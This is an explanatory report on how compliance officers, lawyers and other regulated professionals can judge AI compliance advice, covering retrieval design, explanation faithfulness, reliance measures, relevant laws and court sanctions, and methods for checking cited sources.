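# Explanations, sources and confidence in AI compliance advice: what professionals need before they act on a recommendation

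## What AI compliance advice is, and what it means to trust it well

AI compliance advice is an answer about rules, or a recommendation for meeting them, that an AI system gives to someone who is accountable for the result. Its users include compliance officers, lawyers, tax advisers and clinicians. Their work is regulated, which means that legal or supervisory rules govern its steps and an examiner may later ask them to explain a decision.

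Suppose a compliance officer at an investment firm wants to know which duties apply before the firm offers a new fund to retail clients. The officer asks an assistant, meaning here an AI system built on a language model. It returns a page listing the duties, with links to provisions of the rulebook, a short summary of the model's reasoning and a stated confidence of 90 per cent. The officer now has to decide whether to send the list to the product team.

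Some systems give advice before anyone asks. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes one that monitors rule changes, extracts the obligations in them and flags gaps in a bank's internal policies. The system covers US securities rules, the EU's investment-services rules (MiFID II) and the international bank-capital standards (Basel III). The officer still has much the same decision to make, which is whether the flagged gap is real.

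### Where the answer, links, reasoning and confidence come from

A common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program first searches a document collection, then hands the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built such a system for the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulations. Their collection holds 13,705 passages from 40 documents, and the system works through a question like this:

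1. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. This catches rule numbers and defined terms.
2. A small language model trained on legal text converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and scores how close they are. This catches provisions that express the same idea in other words.
3. The program adds the two scores, giving the keyword score a weight of 20 per cent, and takes the ten best passages. It then drops the weak ones, though it always keeps at least one.
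4. A larger language model gets the question, the remaining passages and an instruction to combine every obligation in them into one answer.

An answer can go wrong before the model starts writing, because the search may not find the correct passage. The search put that passage among its top ten results in 77 per cent of cases, up from 26 per cent for the legal model before the team trained it for search. In the other 23 per cent, the answer rests on the wrong text or on only part of the right text. The wrong text may closely resemble the right one, because provisions in different chapters of a rulebook often have nearly identical wording but differ in scope or exemptions. Our officer could easily ask about retail clients and get a rule for professional ones.

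The links are possible because the program tracks which passages it supplied. They are a form of provenance, the record of which sources, data and steps an answer came from. The officer can tell from a link that the model had a passage available, or that it wrote the passage's label next to a sentence. Someone has to read the passage to judge citation support, which is whether the passage establishes that sentence.

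Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they write the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this trace and withhold the raw version. An assistant can also write a justification after it has produced the answer, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. The officer may be unable to tell whether the screen shows a summary of the trace or a post-hoc explanation. There is also reason to doubt that the trace itself is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer.

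The model may have written a confidence figure such as "90 per cent" in the same way that it wrote the rest of the page, or the program may have calculated it, for instance by putting the question to the model several times and counting how often the answers agree. The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, which neither method guarantees. If it is calibrated, about ninety in every hundred answers marked "90 per cent" will turn out to be right.

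### Why fluent explanations changed the problem

Research on explaining AI developed around models that produce scores rather than advice. A bank's statistical model would estimate a borrower's chance of default, for example, and a separate tool would show which inputs had moved the score. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) describes the two best-known tools. SHAP divides a single prediction into contributions from each input, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated model on cases similar to the one being explained, then reports the simple model's weights, which can be unstable.

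These displays are hard for a non-specialist to understand, but an analyst can check them by changing an input, rerunning the scoring model and seeing whether the stated weights hold up. However, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, concluded from earlier experiments that explanations of this type rarely helped people to follow correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

Palod and colleagues describe the old challenge as getting people to trust a system that did not speak their language. A language model writes in the user's language, and just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. Deußer and colleagues gave two of their models the same compliance questions with and without supporting passages. Without passages, the models wrote plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Yet these answers scored almost as well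 as those written with passages on an automatic quality scale from 0 to 1 (0.657 against 0.668 for one model, and 0.662 against 0.673 for the other).

This is partly because the score penalises contradictions of the rulebook, and a vague answer contradicts very little. A hurried human reader is probably also too lenient on vague answers.

The old and new settings have also begun to merge. Some banks are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into written explanations for call-centre staff or compliance officers. Evite and colleagues warn that these explanations can be plausible but not faithful to the scoring model.

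### Trust, verification and reliance

Trusting advice is different from using it, though people often say "trust" when they mean "use". *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts the definition of trust from Lee and See's widely used 2004 paper on automation. Trust is an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is observable behaviour. A client may follow a bank adviser's advice as the best option available despite distrusting the adviser, or may trust the adviser in general and still turn down a particular suggestion.

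People can check advice after forming an attitude towards it and before acting on it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI for a task, and they separate skepticism, verification and reliance. They define skepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking, and verification as checking it against another source. They also distinguish attempting verification from succeeding.

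The officer's case illustrates these distinctions. An officer who opens the link and reads the provision, but overlooks that its exemption covers only professional clients, has tried to verify the advice and failed. One who has doubts but no time may send the list anyway. Another may reject a good list without checking it.

Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, and few measured skepticism or verification directly. When people in an experiment follow fewer wrong answers, they may have checked the answers and found the errors, or they may just have become warier of everything, in which case they will also discard correct advice.

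Surveys tend to capture trust as an attitude. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey about AI agents for handling EU AI Act requirements, 60 per cent of respondents named faithful source citations as essential for trust and 67 per cent named human involvement. These figures are useful for product design, but they do not show how many respondents would open the citations. Workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses gave a more concrete account in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), describing verification as a routine they carry out before using or sharing AI output. For one of them, this meant doing research in Google instead. A firm can require and observe such a routine, but not an attitude. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that an interface that requires constant checking burdens its users, while one that merely signals that an answer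 has sources may falsely reassure them.

### Appropriate reliance as two fractions

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have each person answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. They calculate two fractions from the results.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right.

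Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1 and exclude every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whose judgement the person relied on.

An invented example shows why one needs both. Officers answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a duty applies, once with an assistant's advice alone and once with the same advice plus a fluent explanation, under otherwise identical conditions.

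| Officer's first answer | Assistant's advice | Cases | Right at the end, bare advice | Right at the end, advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 71 | 77 |

The explanation raises accuracy from 71 to 77 per cent, so a firm that tracked only accuracy would keep it. RAIR rises from 12/30 (0.40) to 24/30 (0.80), but RSR falls from 9/12 (0.75) to 3/12 (0.25). The officers have become more willing to accept advice, good or bad, and their accuracy has improved because this assistant is usually right.

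The explanation leads to twelve more corrections, but also to six more cases in which an officer gives up a right answer for a wrong one. If being misled costs the firm more than twice as much as missing a correction, the firm is worse off with the explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, in which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the example, the officers alone score 62 and the assistant alone scores 80, so together they must score above 80 to pass, and both versions fail. Officers who combined the higher RAIR with the higher RSR would score 83 and pass. Perfect scores on both fractions are unlikely, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

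Real experiments show milder versions of the same thing. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Adding a post-hoc argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60 to 74 per cent and of wrong answers from 54 to 58 per cent. Overall accuracy rose by about four points. With 25 people in each condition, the increase in accepted errors could well be due to chance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with them (37.7 per cent) than without them (40.0 per cent).

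Experienced professionals may instead reject too much correct advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, calculated both fractions from published data on two groups. Lay people judging art had an average RAIR of 0.31 and an RSR of 0.67. Participants in a dermatology study, who had an average of 15.5 years of experience, had a RAIR of 0.10 and an RSR of 0.85. The dermatology group resisted bad advice well but also turned down about nine in ten of the corrections that would have helped them. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and each person saw only five pieces of wrong advice. Still, a firm that worried only about overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, would miss this failure. The art study also suggests a trade-off, since people who resisted misleading advice better tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

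It is unclear how far these figures apply to compliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Most such research also uses tasks with one fixed answer. A list of duties can be correct on four points and omit a fifth, so anyone applying RAIR and RSR to it must first break it into separate judgements and get experts to agree on each.

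### Three people who may need an explanation

Others besides the officer have questions about the advice. Evite and colleagues distinguish three audiences in finance: professionals, regulators and the public. In regulated work generally, these correspond to the professional who acts, the supervisor who examines and the person affected.

Before deciding, a professional needs help mainly with finding out whether the answer is wrong, which usually does not require full knowledge of how the model works. Finance professionals need explanations they can use to decide, to write a file note or to answer a regulator. Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty people working in finance and its regulation, who treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites and saw a system lacking either as a liability, however transparent it was.

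A supervisor, whether a regulator or an internal auditor, typically reviews the officer's decision months later. By then the rulebook may have changed and the firm may have replaced the model, so a clear explanation of how the assistant works today is of little help. The supervisor wants to know what the officer saw at the time and did about it.

The person affected might be a client whom the firm has refused access to the new fund. A list of rulebook passages could be accurate and still be useless to this client. It would probably be more helpful to explain how to contest the decision and to give a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to be different for the outcome to change. The client and the supervisor will usually both take their questions to the firm, and the officer will have to answer them using what the assistant provided and what the officer thought to keep.

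## What the professional must be able to show

Few legal duties to explain AI output apply to a compliance officer's AI assistant. Most such duties cover decisions about a particular person, such as refusing a loan, or regulated types of product, such as medical software. A tool that answers questions about a rulebook usually falls into neither category. The officer must still be able to defend the advice, because professional and supervisory duties apply to whoever acts on it.

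The explanation duties are still useful to the officer, because they may cover another tool the firm uses and they show what legislators and courts accept as an explanation.

| Source of the duty | Who receives the explanation | Does it cover the officer's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | No, its use is not on the high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | No, for the same reason |
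| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | No, for the same reason |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person affected by an automated decision | Only if its output in effect decides that person's case |
| US law on clinical decision support | The clinician | No, it concerns medical advice |
| US guidance on bank models | The bank's own reviewers and its supervisor | Doubtful, it depends on the definition of a model |
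| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The institution's own reviewers and its supervisor | Probably, from May 2027, in banks and insurers |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main explanation duties apply only to high-risk systems. They distinguish the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

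The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the level of accuracy to expect and any known circumstances that could affect that level. They need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore probably comply by supplying a thorough manual, even if the system gives no reasons for individual answers.

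*Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires in the European Commission's edition that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act puts this duty mainly on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. Their objection seems right for office work, because a provider can add a warning to the screen but only the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer has to handle.

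Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then will come under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

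Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision. To answer such a request, a bank has to know both what the output was and how its employee used it.

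The Omnibus did not postpone this right. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, part of an annotated edition of the Act, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the provision that makes Annex III uses high-risk, and the exemption for older systems has no exception for Article 86. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can invoke the right before December 2027. A claimant could reply that the Annex III list already exists and that the legislature did not change the date of Article 86. A lender that uses AI to refuse applicants would be unwise to rely on the deployer's argument.

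Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The essential services entry includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The justice entry covers tools that courts use to research and apply the law, but not a law firm's own research assistant. Using AI to work out which duties apply to a new fund falls under none of the eight.

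The assistant stays off the list because of its purpose, and the officer's review doesn't affect that. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. A bank could not take a credit-scoring tool off the list by having someone approve each refusal. If the officer's firm started using its general assistant to assess loan applicants, the assistant could become a high-risk system and the firm could take on the duties of a provider.

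The officer's employer does have one duty under the AI Act today, set out in Article 4, which applies to every deployer of any AI system. Article 4 used to require firms to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but since the Omnibus they only have to take measures to support that literacy. The duty concerns training, so it gives the officer no right to an explanation of any particular answer.

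### Data protection and automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. The law allows exceptions, for instance with the person's explicit consent, but the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

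The EU Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 as covering some tools whose output a person reads first, even though the word "solely" seems to exclude them. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same logic, having an employee approve whatever the assistant recommends about a client may give a firm little protection.

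In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The customer relied on Article 15, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

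An explanation has to be understandable and accurately describe how the AI reached its recommendation. A firm that passes a language model's post-hoc explanation on to a client could be giving a false account.

### Advice to clinicians

US law on medical software comes closest to describing what the officer needs. Since 2016, software that gives recommendations to clinicians has not been regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

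The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the condition in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. Developers should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data it uses and how they validated the software. The clinician should also see the relevant facts about the patient and learn if any are missing. The exemption does not cover software for time-critical decisions, because a clinician in an emergency may not have time for a review.

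The FDA applies this test only to medical advice, so it doesn't cover a hospital's own compliance assistant. It still works well as a standard for compliance advice, because it concerns what a professional can do with the material on the screen. The officer needs the provision, its definitions and its exemptions, plus the facts about the fund that the assistant used. One weakness of the test is that it depends on the software's intended use and what the software makes possible, so exempt software stays exempt even if a clinician never looks at the basis for its advice.

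### Rules for banks and insurers

Bank supervisors mostly want an institution to keep its models under control, so the explanations go to its own reviewers and to the supervisor. This approach goes back to SR 11-7, US guidance from 2011 in which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". Effective challenge is critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made.

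The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A formula for credit losses fits that definition, but an assistant that writes paragraphs about rules fits it poorly. A US bank should therefore check whether the guidance its supervisor now applies covers generative AI. Even if it does not, the bank might apply effective challenge to the assistant, since this requires only reviewers who know the rulebook and have enough influence to get the tool changed.

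Canada defines a model more broadly. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, covers any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. An internal advice tool appears to qualify, although the amount of control required depends on the risk. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that institutions had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. No institution can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a sentence, but it can more realistically show which sources the assistant used, how the institution tested it and who reviewed its answers.

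The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) instead released examples of good and poor practice in November and urged firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience (Prickett, 2026, *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*). Such examples can indicate what a supervisor looks for, but they do not require firms to explain each answer. If the focus is on consumer outcomes, an internal assistant matters mainly when its errors reach customers, for example when the officer's list omits a disclosure that clients should have received.

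### Why the professional stays responsible

Courts provide the clearest record of who answers for wrong AI advice, because judges and opponents may check the work lawyers submit. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He had identified 912 cases by mid-November 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker of such matters listed 2,203 in autumn 2026, including 1,264 from that year.

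These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. They also include many people who had no lawyer. Of the fifty newest entries in the November 2025 version of Charlotin's database, 24 concerned lawyers, 24 concerned people representing themselves, one concerned an expert witness and one concerned a judge.

The types of error are more informative for the officer. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Checking that the authority exists would not have caught this. Chatbots also invent material other than legal sources. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained police testimony made up by the chatbot.

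In *Cojom v. Roblen*, decided in November 2025, a federal court in Connecticut imposed a $500 sanction after a lawyer cited three cases that did not exist. Charlotin's database quotes the decision at length. The court said that a lawyer's duty of candour to the court comes before the use of a tool of questionable reliability. It also complained that investigating the citations took time it should have spent on the dispute itself. It did not object to lawyers using AI, and it compared the technology's likely effect on legal research to that of the internet.

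This responsibility applies whether or not AI caused the error. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, another case in the database, the court accepted a technical audit suggesting that a human had introduced the mistakes, but the database still records a fine and an order to pay costs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", and who fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer who had already lost a case as a sanction then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his AI use.

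A firm's AI policy may protect the firm without protecting the individual. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. After someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so the court did not penalize it but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

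Some rule-makers now want to make the duty explicit. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a proposal in Texas, anyone signing a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Either rule would hold the lawyer responsible, whichever tool the lawyer used.

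Sanctions against lawyers are only an analogy for what might happen to a compliance officer, who owes no duty of candour to a court when writing to the product team. But the officer's position may be riskier in one respect, because an internal memo normally has no opponent reading it. The Connecticut court considered the fake citations especially dangerous because the other party had no lawyer who could have spotted them. A mistake in a memo may likewise survive until an examination or a customer complaint. The officer is usually the last person who can check the source before the firm acts.

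### What finance professionals ask for

Legal texts leave open much of what makes an explanation usable at work. Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues had their twenty interviewees rank five considerations (accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed) and then justify their rankings. The interviewees included executives, developers and regulators, and each had worked with an AI system for at least six months.

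They meant different things by accuracy depending on the tool. For scoring models, they meant error rates and stable performance, while for assistants that answer questions from documents, they wanted the answer to come from the source. One of them called an inaccurate explanation a "double issue", because it leaves people unable to tell what originally went wrong.

A few interviewees ranked compliance low, but mostly because they took it for granted. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial system without explainability would not get approval. Two others said that European banking authorities do not allow opaque models in decision-making, though this is their account of supervisory practice rather than the text of a rule. Someone working under a lighter regime was hardly ever asked how the model worked. What professionals consider essential seems to depend partly on what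 their supervisor asks about.

Colleagues' willingness to adopt a tool depended on how easily they could understand it. One interviewee showed charts of SHAP values to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team could not follow them, so the interviewee had to translate the charts by hand into descriptions of how each factor behaved. Another gave customers a very simple reason, such as a balance that was too low, and kept the technical detail for auditors and developers who needed to trace the decision back. Speed also mattered. Financial-crime investigators had targets of one to three days for clearing a case, and one interviewee doubted that anyone would use a model that took an hour to respond.

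The interviews are good evidence of what people in finance say they need, but weaker evidence of how common these views are, because Evite and colleagues recruited through their own project network, social media and referrals, and most participants worked in Europe. The team did not analyse the rankings statistically, which was sensible with so few people. They also did not test whether the interviewees would notice a wrong answer. This matters most for ease of understanding, because a clear explanation can persuade people to adopt a tool and still lead them to rely on it too much.

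### Requirements for an internal assistant

The requirements below combine the parts of the rules, rulings and interviews that make sense for a tool whose user is accountable for the result. No single rule imposes all of them on the officer's assistant.

1. The officer can open the passage behind each statement and judge from it, without trusting the assistant, whether the statement is right.
2. Each passage exists, applies to the client and date in question, and supports the statement attached to it.
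3. Any account of how the assistant reached its answer is faithful. If nobody can establish that, the screen presents the account as a justification written afterwards.
4. Users know what the firm or the provider tested the assistant on, how often it was wrong and where it tends to fail.
5. The person who reviews an answer has the knowledge, time and authority to reject it.
6. The explanation is plain enough for that person to use during ordinary work, and for a colleague who never saw the assistant to follow.
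7. The firm can later show a supervisor, or tell an affected client, what part the assistant played and what the main reasons for the decision were. This takes a record made at the time.

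## Checking the sources behind an answer

The officer now has a list of duties for the new fund, each with a link to the rulebook. The officer can use the four questions in the table below to check whether the links support the list. Asking them in order saves work, because there is no need to study a passage that does not exist or that a newer one has replaced. The failures also get harder to see further down the table.

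| Question | Typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The model makes up a rule number or a quotation | The link opens nothing or the wrong thing, or a search for the quoted words finds no match |
| Is it the version in force? | The text predates an amendment, or is newer than the events in question | The page looks normal, apart from its dates |
| Does it support the claim? | The passage is on the right subject but covers other clients or conditions | The officer has to read the passage against the sentence |
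| Is anything missing? | The answer leaves out a duty or an exception | Nothing on the screen shows it |

### Does the source exist?

Invented sources are the best-known failure and the easiest to catch. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. Later models did far better than the first ones, but the hallucination rate did not fall consistently. It was around 25 per cent for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to look up. The data end in late 2025.

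An assistant that answers from a fixed rulebook should cite sources more reliably, because the program can check every cited label against the passages it supplied and reject any that are not among them. It can also check that quotations appear in those passages. Quotations need checking even when the source is real. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) shows a court filing that cites a real case correctly but quotes two sentences that do not appear in the opinion.

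Recent models are good at quoting word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how many of a model's clinical claims came with a quotation that passed an automatic comparison with the source. Under the strictest way of matching quotations to claims, the share was 34 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 98 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. A firm can reasonably demand exact quotations from its assistant, but a matching quotation shows only that the words are in the source. They may come from a rule that applies to someone else.

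A source can be real even if a search fails to find it. Liu and colleagues' test set contains 132 genuine citations that a search of a large free database of US court opinions failed to find, often because they use a commercial publisher's numbering. One AI checker flagged 66 per cent of these as hallucinated when built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 25 per cent when built on GPT-5, because that version more often searched elsewhere. An officer who cannot find a provision should likewise try the regulator's site before concluding that the assistant made it up.

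### Is it the version in force?

The version of the law that governs the facts may not be the newest. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the date of the legally relevant events usually decides which version applies, so a dispute that arises after an amendment may still fall under the earlier law. There are exceptions, such as when a newer provision protects people better. Our officer needs the rules that will apply on the day the fund goes on sale, while a colleague handling a complaint about a 2024 sale probably needs the 2024 rules.

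Language models apply the wrong version of a statute in two ways. They apply a rule that the legislature amended after their training ended, or they apply a newer provision when an older one governs the facts. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests for both errors with 312 questions on German statutes.

Searching a collection before answering helps only if the collection holds the right version of the law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, compared an index of current law with a historical one. Searches found the correct sections 40 per cent of the time in the current index and 48 per cent in the historical one. A current index omits repealed laws, so a search cannot find them there. When 13 models received the correct historical text directly, their scores improved about three times as much on repealed provisions as on amended ones.

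A source can be out of date without any obvious sign of it, as the AI Omnibus showed when it changed the EU AI Act's deadlines in July 2026. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested assistants on the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, and the Omnibus entered into force while the tests were still running. One test question was whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, the original dividing line between old and new systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, that line is now 2 December 2027.

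Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring system that came on the market in October 2026. An assistant working from the original 2024 text would treat the system as new, say that the full set of duties applies, and link to a genuine article containing the old date. Under the amended text, the system counts as an old one, and the duties apply only if its design changes significantly. The link works and the article supports the assistant's claim, so the only sign of the error is that the page shows the 2024 text.

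Prior and colleagues conclude that a system should treat validity in time as a hard constraint. Their system extracts the date of the facts from the question and filters out provisions that were not in force on that date. A simpler safeguard is a dated list of which document replaced which, like the one used in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). That paper also cites earlier findings that outdated passages can make a model abandon correct answers, and that telling a larger model when the old text stopped applying helps. At a minimum, the assistant should print the dates of validity next to each passage, so that the officer can see them too.

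### Does it support the claim?

The best-known error rates for legal research tools come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested commercial tools that answer from retrieved documents. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free. Demir reports that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, compared with at least 58 per cent for general-purpose models in a related study. The products have changed since these results were published in 2025, so the figures are no longer current. But this type of error persists. Demir also mentions a US federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on output from Westlaw's AI tool without checking it.

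A source that is real, current and on the right subject can still fail to support an answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. That limit doesn't apply to this person, because the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

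The same mistake is easy to make with compliance answers. When the officer opens a link, it helps to compare the answer with the source on who the rule covers, what conditions trigger it and what exceptions appear nearby. Taranukhin and Shwartz add the status of the source to these checks. An agency's FAQ may describe a duty accurately, but it does not have the force of the statute.

One cause of these errors is that models seldom indicate that none of the passages they were given fits. Demir tested this with excerpts from US court opinions, each with five candidate statements of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the items, he replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, still picked one of the statements in 38 to 86 per cent of these items. Most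 were small, cheap models, and Demir ran those with a reasoning setting at the lowest level above none, so slower models might do better. In practice, though, the correct passage is often missing. The search in the Abu Dhabi system described earlier regularly failed to find it, and a model will then often cite the closest passage it has.

### Is anything missing?

Omitted sources are the hardest failure to notice, because there is no link to open. One question Virgolin and colleagues used concerns a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system from a vendor, adapts it with local data and puts it into service under its own brand. It wants to know which parts of the AI Act to read to classify the system and itself, and whether it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The answer key lists six provisions, and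 Pharos Labs, the assistant with the best overall score, cited three of them.

| Provision | What it settles for the contractor | Did Pharos Labs cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) | Uses listed in Annex III are high-risk | No |
| Annex III, point 2 | Critical infrastructure, including gas supply, is on the list | Yes |
| Article 25(1) | When a company that rebrands a system becomes its provider | Yes |
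| Article 16 | The duties of a provider | No, though its text mentions them |
| Article 26 | The duties of a deployer | No |
| Article 27(1) | The assessment is not required for uses under point 2 | Yes |

The benchmark has two scores for references. Reference correctness is the share of expected references that the assistant cited, here 3/6, or 50 per cent. Reference conciseness falls as the assistant cites references that were not expected. It is the number of expected references divided by the sum of expected and extra references, here 6/(6 + 0), or 100 per cent.

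All three links in this answer lead to real provisions that bear on the question, but a contractor who opened them could be satisfied with the answer without learning that a deployer has duties of its own. Pharos Labs was not unusual in leaving something out. Eight systems were each tested in two ways on this question, and 15 of the 16 answers missed at least one expected reference.

Following the cross-references would have helped only partly. Article 25(1) refers to Article 16, and Article 27(1) refers to Article 6(2), but neither refers to Article 26. To find it, the contractor has to notice that it both brands and uses the system, then look up the duties for each role. The officer can do the same for the fund by listing the firm's roles (say, manufacturer and distributor) before reading the assistant's list, then checking that the list includes the duties for each role.

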